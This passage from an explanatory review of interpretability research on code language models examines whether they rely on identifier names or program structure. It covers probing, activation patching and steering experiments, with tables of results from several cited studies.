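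The two figures are compatible because a correct ranking requires only that the edited version score lower than the original. Suppose a probe gives the original a score of 1.4 and the edited version 0.9, and anything above 0.5 counts as having the role. The ranking is correct, but the edited variable keeps its old label. The reported accuracies imply that the probes assigned the role to roughly 95% of the original variables. The edits therefore reduced the share with the label by only about 25 percentage points, whereas a perfect classifier would have given it to none of the edited variables.

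The cutoff may be part of the problem, because the researchers chose it using pairs of different variables, which are easier to tell apart than two versions of the same one. But a probe that mainly tracked behaviour should still have rejected more of the edited variables. Its score must depend heavily on things that the edits did not change, such as the starting value, the loop and the names. Neutral renaming had so little effect that the surrounding code probably matters more here than the variable's name. Running the edited programs with neutral names would test this directly.

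The position of the probe also matters. If an edit changes only the right-hand side of `total = total + result`, a left-to-right model has the same hidden state at the first `total` in both versions, so no probe there could distinguish the two versions. This explains why probes at the variable's position did little better than chance.

At the end of the statement, probes ranked 79.0% to 91.5% of pairs correctly, nearly as many as at the inserted mention, so the extra `print(total)` did not cause most of the improvement. A probe at a variable's own position is also more likely to rely on the name, because the hidden state there may contain little information about the code that determines the role. A low score at that position does not show that the model fails to represent the role later.

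### Predicting operators without a probe

A probe's accuracy can drop because of the probe or because of the model. In *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023) avoided this ambiguity by using the models' own predictions. CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT were trained to fill in hidden tokens, so the researchers hid the operator in a comparison and had the models predict it.

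They did this for Java code in its original form and after a rewrite that preserves its behaviour but requires a different operator. In one kind of rewrite, they swapped the two branches of an `if` statement:

```java
if (a == b) { return true; } else { return false; }

if (a != b) { return false; } else { return true; }
```

In the other, they swapped the two sides of the comparison, so that `a < b` became `b > a`. A model that always chose the most common operator could not get both versions right. They then repeated the test after renaming local variables to `var1`, `var2` and so on. The table gives the percentage of cases where a model got both versions right. RoBERTa is the model trained on English.

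| Model | Swapped branches, original names | Swapped branches, renamed | Swapped sides, original names | Swapped sides, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT | 65.2 | 64.6 | 90.7 | 86.1 |
| CodeBERT | 59.0 | 58.4 | 86.8 | 81.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10.4 | 11.4 |

Renaming local variables lowered GraphCodeBERT's score by about half a point in one test and about four in the other. (The exact loss is uncertain because the paper gives both 90.7% and 89.9% for the same result.) CodeBERT lost up to five points. GraphCodeBERT's score for swapped branches fell further, from 65.2% to 52.5%, when the researchers moved the condition out of the `if` statement and into a separate variable. The model was evidently more sensitive to how the code was arranged than to the names of local variables.

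Memorised conditions do not explain the result either. With the renamed code, about 83% of the conditions did not appear in the training data in either form, and GraphCodeBERT still got both versions right in 59.6% of those cases.

But the renaming covered only variables declared inside a method. Methods, parameters and fields kept their names, which can reveal the answer. In a method called `isEqual`, for example, the name shows which branch should return `true`. Many comparisons also follow standard patterns, such as checking whether an object exists before using it. The experiment shows that these models could choose an operator without the names of local variables, but not without any descriptive names.

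### Tracking values through arbitrary names

Researchers can remove the descriptive content of all names by generating programs whose names are unrelated to the answer. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Brewing into Resolution* with 24,300 short Python programs whose results are single digits. They drew function, variable and parameter names at random from shared pools and never used the same name for two things in one program. At each layer of 16 models, they used a linear probe to predict the program's result from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

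The researchers also tested whether the model itself could use that hidden state. They copied it into a prompt that contained the question but not the program, and let the remaining layers produce an answer. In Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe's first correct answer came an average of 10.7 layers (about 38% of the model's depth) before the first layer at which both methods were correct. A probe that picks among ten digits at many layers will sometimes be right by luck, but the main findings held when the researchers required correct answers at two or three layers in a row.

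These results could not have come from the names, although some could have come from other parts of the text. In some of the programs, the result is a digit that the code passes along unchanged. In others, an `if` statement returns one of two digits, so a guess between them would often be right. The programs with loops are a better test. One starts with 3 and 4, updates them four times and returns 5, which appears nowhere in the code.

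The best evidence that a model can track data flow without descriptive names comes from a very small transformer, with 38 million parameters. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained it on 17-line programs that use single letters as variables. Each line but the last sets a variable to a digit or to another variable, and the last line names the variable whose value the model must give. For example, after `k = 2`, `j = k` and `w = j`, the value of `w` is 2. The chains have up to four steps, and every program also contains assignments irrelevant to the answer.

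The trained model was right more than 99.9% of the time. Early in training, it had reached 56% largely by giving the number on the first or second line, a shortcut that didn't depend on names. To find out how the final model worked, Wu and colleagues used activation patching. They changed the digit at the start of a chain, ran the model on the new program, and copied individual hidden states from that run into the run on the original program. The copied states usually changed the answer when they came from variables along the correct chain, near its start in earlier layers and further along it in later ones. The exceptions were mostly programs with the answer on the first line, where the model still used part of its old shortcut.

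The model must match spellings at every step, because the repeated letter links `j = k` to `k = 2`. But matching the letter in the question is not enough, since `w` never appears on the same line as 2. This shows that a transformer can learn to follow data flow through arbitrary names, but not how far models trained on ordinary code do so, since they have descriptive names to help them.

### Steering a model with role directions

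When names are controlled, hidden states still contain some information about types and roles, and contradictory names can interfere with what a type probe recovers. The model may not use this information when it writes code. *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* tested whether it does by steering, which means changing a model's internal numbers along a chosen direction while it generates text.

Most of the directions came from sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into a small number of active features and rebuild it from them, losing some information. Probes on the rebuilt hidden states ranked 73.9% to 78.4% of the edited pairs correctly, about the same as the 75% for the classifier given fragments of the code. The researchers selected features associated with five of the roles and tested them in three Gemma models on short Python problems. They added a feature's direction at every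 generated token to introduce a role, or removed it from the model altogether to suppress one.

Removal often had the intended effect on the role, but usually at the cost of a working program.

| Model | Role disappeared | Role disappeared and the program passed its tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41 of 91 | 2 of 91 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72 of 109 | 4 of 109 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 131 of 187 | 15 of 187 |

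A role can also disappear because the program no longer works, so the last column is the better measure. The rates in that column were only 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points higher than those for random features, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Adding a feature did no better, with differences of 0.9 to 1.9 points. All six cases the researchers drew at random failed their tests. Some other cases were striking successes, such as a function that had only returned 0 and became a working search for the most common item in a list, but the researchers picked that example by hand.

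A smaller experiment compared the probes' own directions with those from the autoencoders. The steering strength was chosen so that it would not break programs that already worked. For ten of the eleven combinations of model and role, the best strength was zero. In the remaining combination, the probe's direction introduced the role in three of five programs, but only one of those three passed its tests, the same number as with a random direction.

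## Whether a model's answers depend on names or on structure

In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, probes read variable roles from hidden states fairly well, but steering along role directions seldom produced a working program with the intended role. Information can be present in a hidden state without affecting the model's output. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what happens to the answer.

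### Readable and used information

In the invented hidden state from the discussion of name leaks, *s* records the type that the program gives a variable and *n* records the type that its name suggests. If the later layers computed the model's answer from *n* alone, a probe could still recover the right type from *s* every time. But changing *s* from 1 to −1 would not affect the answer, whereas changing *n* would.

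Activation patching, which Wu and colleagues used on their small transformer, applies this test to real models. It copies a hidden state from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the destination. If the destination run's output moves towards the source's, the later layers must have used some difference between the copied state and the one it replaced.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found that probing and patching can give opposite results in a 12-layer transformer trained to count shapes in images. They took a picture of two shapes, removed one to make a second picture, and copied the hidden state of the remaining shape from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's count from 1 to 2, even though probes recovered the count poorly from such states. In the final layers, probes recovered the count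 more than 90% of the time, but copying the state had no effect, because the model gives its answer from a separate summary token and the shape's own state no longer influenced it by then.

Language models show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke down a probe for true and false statements into smaller features and removed some of them from the model. Removing features chosen partly for their activity changed the model's behaviour 17.6% of the time, nearly three times as often as removing those that best matched the probe's direction.

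A patch that has no effect is weaker evidence than one that works, because the model may hold the same information at another position. A patch that works shows that the difference between the two inputs matters where the patch was applied. To study names or structure, researchers therefore need two programs that differ only in the one they are studying.

### Programs whose names and code disagree

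Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, built both kinds of pair. They wrote 45 short Python programs in three versions each, 135 in all. An example in the same style is:

```python
def is_even(n):
    return n % 2 == 0

print(is_even(4))
```

In this version, which they call aligned, the name and the code agree. The other two each contain a small change that makes them conflict:

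| Version | Name | Comparison | Program prints | Name suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | `is_even` | `== 0` | True | True |
| Changed cue | `is_odd` | `== 0` | True | False |
| Changed code | `is_even` | `== 1` | False | True |

A cue is anything that hints at the program's behaviour without affecting it. Some of the cues are comments rather than names, and the published results combine the two, so they measure the influence of descriptive words in general, not of identifiers alone.

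The researchers asked four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2023 and 2024, to predict what each program prints. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Aligned | Changed cue | Changed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 88.9 | 44.4 | 42.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 64.4 | 44.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 73.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.8 | 35.6 | 33.3 |

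The average drop is 39.7 percentage points. Missing information doesn't explain it, because the code determines the output. Unfamiliar input is also an unlikely explanation, since the change swaps one ordinary word or number for another.

The 39.7-point fall is not an estimate of how much a false name hurts on ordinary code, because Abdelsalam and colleagues kept a pair of programs only if at least one of the four models got the aligned version right and then gave the answer suggested by the cue in the conflicting version. This rule guarantees that at least a quarter of all the comparisons go from right to wrong. Selection alone therefore accounts for a fall of about 25 points, less any cases where a conflict turned a wrong answer into a right one. The remaining 15 points or so arose because programs chosen for misleading one model often misled others too.

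On conflicting programs, models gave the wrong answer suggested by the cue up to 49% of the time, depending on the model and the kind of change. In several cases these answers outnumbered the correct ones. This fits the Face/Off result in which models chose the description that matched the borrowed names. But where a program can print only True or False, as in the example, almost any wrong answer will agree with the cue, whatever caused the mistake. Errors that follow the cue are better evidence that the cue caused them when the program has many possible outputs.

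The models also wrote three test assertions for each program, such as `assert compute(4) == True`. On aligned programs, 78% to 90% of the assertions matched what the code does. The share fell by 19 to 32 percentage points when the cue changed and by 30 to 44 points when the code changed. Up to 15% of the assertions used inputs for which the code and the cue give the same result, so they passed without exposing the conflict.

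Following the cue is less clearly a mistake here. A programmer who sees a function called `is_even` that returns True for odd numbers might well decide that the code is wrong and write a test that fails. Predicting the output is a better measure of whether names override code, because the code alone determines the correct answer.

### Tracing the change through the layers

To find where the conflict affected the answer, Abdelsalam and colleagues patched hidden states between the aligned and conflicting versions in both directions, one position at one layer at a time. They had chosen changes that left the number of tokens the same for each of the four models, so every position in one version had a counterpart in the other.

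They measured the effect with a recovery score. A model gives every possible next token a number called a logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. Let *m* be the logit of the answer associated with the source program minus the logit of the answer associated with the destination program. Scores of this kind normally take the form

recovery = (m_patched − m_D) / (m_S − m_D),

where m_S and m_D are the values of *m* in the unpatched source and destination runs. A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it reproduced the source run's preference in full.

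Suppose the source is the `is_odd` version, for which a model wrongly favours False, and the destination is the aligned version, for which it favours True. Using invented logits, let *m* be 2 in the source run and −3 in the destination run. If a patch raises *m* from −3 to −0.4, the recovery is 2.6 / 5 = 0.52. The model still favours True, but by much less. When *m* is nearly the same in both runs, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny change produces a large recovery, so the researchers checked their results with a minimum gap of 0.1.

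The 45 programs, two kinds of change, four models and two directions gave 720 sets of patches. The strongest effects followed a regular path:

| Patched position | Layer with the strongest effect (median) | Median recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The changed word or number | about 2 | 1.01 |
| Influential tokens in between | 10 to 11 | 0.52 |
| The last token before the answer | 23 to 26 | 1.00 |

Qwen2.5 has 28 layers and the other models have 32. Intermediate tokens counted as influential if their recovery reached 0.3, which partly explains why their median recovery is well above zero. Each set had an average of 3.67 such tokens and a median of only one.

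The method largely guarantees the scores near 1 at the two ends. At one end, replacing the hidden state of the changed word or number before other positions have used it is almost the same as editing the program, because the two programs differ only there. At the other end, the model computes its next token from the last position alone, so copying that position's final state would reproduce the source's answer exactly. The result is more informative between the two ends, where much of the changed word's effect passed through a few tokens rather than spreading thinly over everything after it.

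In one example, Qwen2.5 received a program whose cue had changed from "even" to "odd". Strong effects appeared first at "odd", then at a token `0` in the code that tests whether a number is even, and last at the end of the prompt. The false cue had therefore altered a hidden state at a position that belongs to the program's structure. This lends some support to one explanation for the drop in Gorgone and Carcassi's type probes under misleading names, which is that a false name changes the model's representation of the program itself. However, it is a single example and concerns a condition rather than a type.

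In pairs where only the cue changed, any difference that a patch carried across must have come from the cue, so the models' answers depended on descriptive words that had no effect on the program. Pairs where only the code changed show, by the same reasoning, that the answers also depended on the code. The path through the layers was similar in both cases. These models evidently combine the two sources, and their answers often follow the wrong one.

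When the model wrote tests, the effect followed the same path with an extra stage. It passed from the influential tokens in the program, at layers 8 to 10, to a few tokens of the test that the model had already written, at layers 11 to 13. It then reached the point where the model had to supply the expected value.

Patching whole hidden states doesn't show which parts of the network move the information or how they weigh a name against an operator. The experiments also used only 45 short programs and four older models, so they don't show how common conflicts between names and operators are or how current models handle them.

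### Restoring type predictions after renaming

*Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (Lucchetti and Guha, 2024) uses a different intervention to test whether a model that gives a wrong answer after renaming could still have given the right one. It studies StarCoderBase, a code model with versions of 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Lucchetti and Guha removed one type annotation from a real Python or TypeScript (JavaScript with optional types) file and had the model fill the gap. The model received the code before and after the gap, followed by a marker where its answer should begin.

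They started with gaps the model filled correctly, then edited the rest of the file until it made a mistake. The edits renamed variables, renamed types or deleted other annotations. In one 70-line file, renaming the parameter `config` to `__tmp0` was enough to change the model's answer from `dict`, Python's dictionary type, to `Repository`, a type the model had made up.

For each layer ℓ, they then calculated the average difference between the model's hidden states on the original and edited files:

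v_ℓ = (1/|D|) Σ [A_ℓ(x⁺) − A_ℓ(x⁻)].

Here x⁺ is an original file, x⁻ is its edited version, A_ℓ is the hidden state at the marker, and *D* is the collection of pairs. To steer the model on a new edited file, the researchers added v_ℓ to the hidden state at the marker in five neighbouring layers and let the model continue.

Suppose, for example, that the difference is (2, 1) for a file where the missing type is a number and (2, −1) for one where it is a string. Averaging them gives (2, 0), which keeps what the two differences have in common and cancels the parts specific to each type.

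The model got every test file wrong after editing, so its accuracy without steering was zero. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the steering vector, then with a random vector. The test files came from different programs than the ones used to compute the steering vector.

| Edits to the file | 1B, Python | 1B, TypeScript | 7B, Python | 7B, TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 24 / 17 | 29 / 26 | 20 / 11 | 26 / 9 |
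| Renamed types | 90 / 10 | 75 / 11 | 84 / 7 | 69 / 7 |
| Removed annotations | 48 / 20 | 41 / 31 | 49 / 11 | 39 / 18 |
| Renamed types and variables | 56 / 13 | 49 / 9 | 56 / 10 | 36 / 5 |
| All three | 36 / 16 | 51 / 11 | 50 / 10 | 40 / 4 |

Steering worked best when types had been renamed and worst when variables had been. In the smaller model, it corrected only three to seven percentage points more of the renamed-variable files than a random vector did. Renaming variables is the edit closest to the other renaming experiments, so the 90% figure should not be taken as the effect of renaming in general.

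The vectors also worked across languages. This table gives the smaller model's accuracy with a vector from the same language as the test files and with one from the other language.

| Edits to the file | Python files, Python vector | Python files, TypeScript vector | TypeScript files, TypeScript vector | TypeScript files, Python vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | 24 | 24 | 29 | 20 |
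| Renamed types | 90 | 85 | 75 | 77 |
| Removed annotations | 48 | 38 | 41 | 36 |
| Renamed types and variables | 56 | 38 | 49 | 55 |
| All three | 36 | 27 | 51 | 34 |

Transfer was nearly complete for renamed types but fell short by 9 to 17 points when the files contained all three edits. A vector that worked only by restoring particular Python words would have been very unlikely to do so well on TypeScript.

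In 2025, Lucchetti and Guha published an expanded version of the paper under the same title, covering five models from four families. Steering corrected 50% to 60% of the errors in TypeScript files with all kinds of edits, and up to 80% of those with renamed types. Putting two worked examples in the prompt almost always helped less.

### What the steering vector supplies

In the 2024 version, Lucchetti and Guha suggest that the edits made the files so unlike the training data that the model failed to recognise that it had to predict a type. Steering would then help by redirecting the model to that task. The 2025 version says more broadly that the models have a robust mechanism for predicting types, which sometimes fails to activate.

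The vector might instead push the model towards likely types in general. The test data rule out the simplest version of this, in which the vector makes a common answer such as `str` more probable everywhere. No type occurs more than 25 times among the 484 Python files with renamed types, so a model that always gave the same answer would be right at most about 5% of the time, far below 90%.

The vector might instead have a subtler effect that is harder to rule out, making ordinary type names more probable as a group while the rest of the file determines which one ranks first. Since the vector is the same for every file, it can't contain the answer for any particular variable. The model must still get the evidence for `dict` in one file and `str` in another from the edited code. This is the experiment's most solid conclusion, and it holds under both readings.

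That evidence may not have been structural. The edits stopped as soon as the model made a mistake, so many descriptive names usually remained. In the file where `config` became `__tmp0`, the next line still passed the variable to a function called `get_producer_config` and stored the result as `producer_config`. A steered model could have inferred from those names that the variable was a dictionary. Testing steering on files where every name was anonymous or misleading would have ruled this out, but Lucchetti and Guha didn't do so.

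Some of the errors also suggest that the model had recognised its task. `Repository` is wrong, but it looks like the name of a type, so the model had apparently worked out that the gap needed one. In the 2025 version, many wrong answers were valid but vague, such as `any`, which accepts every value, or `dict` where the programmer had used a more specific type called `Config`. Steering was less effective when the wrong type still passed the type checker (correlation −0.69), and it didn't make vague answers more precise. This may partly explain the poor results with renamed variables, because without the original name the code may permit several types.

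When Lucchetti and Guha fine-tuned the smaller model on Python files with renamed types, it matched the accuracy of steering within one pass through the data. This suggests that renaming the types had mostly made the files unfamiliar, and that the model already had much of the ability it needed to predict types in them.

Research on steering in other tasks gives further reasons for caution. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested whether steering recreates the state a model naturally enters when it performs a task. They steered two language models towards translating English into Spanish and towards putting verbs in the past tense. The vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the typical natural difference between prompts with and without a clear task, and vectors of natural size had little effect. Steering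 produced the right answers without recreating the natural state at the steered layer.

This objection applies only partly to types. Lucchetti and Guha's vector is an average of natural differences, added without scaling, so at any one layer it cannot be larger than the average size of those differences. Adding it at five layers makes the total change larger, but probably nowhere near 26 times larger. Whatever a vector's size, though, its success doesn't reveal what it represents. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found that many vectors pointing in different directions change a model's behaviour in the same way.

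Shih and colleagues also ran a stricter test. They trained 7-billion-parameter models to apply a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. They altered the hidden state behind one written state, leaving the text unchanged. In two versions of the task, the model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% after random alterations of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match, so the model was computing with the altered value, not just favouring a particular answer.

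An equivalent test for types could use programs like those of Gorgone and Carcassi, in which the model must choose the function that accepts a given argument. Researchers would change the hidden state to encode a string instead of a number, then check whether the model switched to the function that accepts strings. If it did, and the type of the result changed to match, the model would be using the encoded type as a type. Steering a single annotation back to its original value can't show this.

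### Following bindings through meaningless names

Evidence that models use structure is firmer in a much simpler setting. Wu and colleagues trained their transformer on chains of single-letter assignments, and it had to use the bindings, which link each variable to the value or variable assigned to it.

Consider a program with these lines among its 17:

```python
b = 8
q = b
z = q
```

The last line prompts the model for the value of `z`. Each layer of the model contains eight attention heads, separate units that move information between positions. Patching showed that heads in layers 6 and 7 carried the 8 to the `b` in `q = b`, and heads in layers 7 to 9 carried it further along the chain. Heads in layer 11 then moved it to the position where the model answers. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps of longer chains, which suggests that the model reuses the same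 operation instead of learning a separate one for each step.

The researchers also looked for the parts of the hidden state that represent values and names. After compressing the states at the right-hand side of each line to 256 numbers, they found 10 that predicted the line's digit and 26 that predicted the variable being assigned. Swapping only the first group between two programs had the intended effect 92% of the time, and swapping only the second did so 87%. The model therefore uses names here only to identify which earlier line to consult.

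Memorising programs doesn't explain the result. A model trained with a tenth of the variable-number combinations left out handled those combinations about as well as a model trained on all of them. The original model had also seen chains of at most four steps in training, but it accurately followed chains of up to 13 unless the answer was on one of the first two lines.

Wu and colleagues trained linear probes to read the value of every variable from the model's hidden state at the end of each line. The best layer gave the full set of values correctly only 8.9% of the time, and the value of an individual assigned variable 30.9% of the time. Yet the model answered almost every question correctly, so the probes alone would have been misleading. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model tracks only the bindings relevant to the question. But the question comes last and the model reads from left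 to right, so it processes the assignments before it has any information about which chain will matter. It more likely works out each binding at its own line, which would spread the values over many positions, and a probe that reads one position at a time would miss most of them.

The study shows that a transformer can learn to follow such chains from examples alone, without any built-in procedure for looking up variables. Its patching experiments traced a changed value along the chain, which sets a standard of evidence for stronger claims about larger models.

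It doesn't settle what large models do with ordinary code. The programs contain no arithmetic, loops, conditions or function calls, and the model trained only on these programs. More importantly, a model trained on code with descriptive names can often reduce its training loss by learning what the names usually mean, without following any bindings.

Even in this setting, the model kept part of its early shortcut of answering with the number on the first line. Its accuracy on programs whose answer was on the first line fell sharply when the programs were much shorter or longer than those in its training data. A model trained on ordinary code could similarly keep its associations between names and behaviour while also being able to follow the program.
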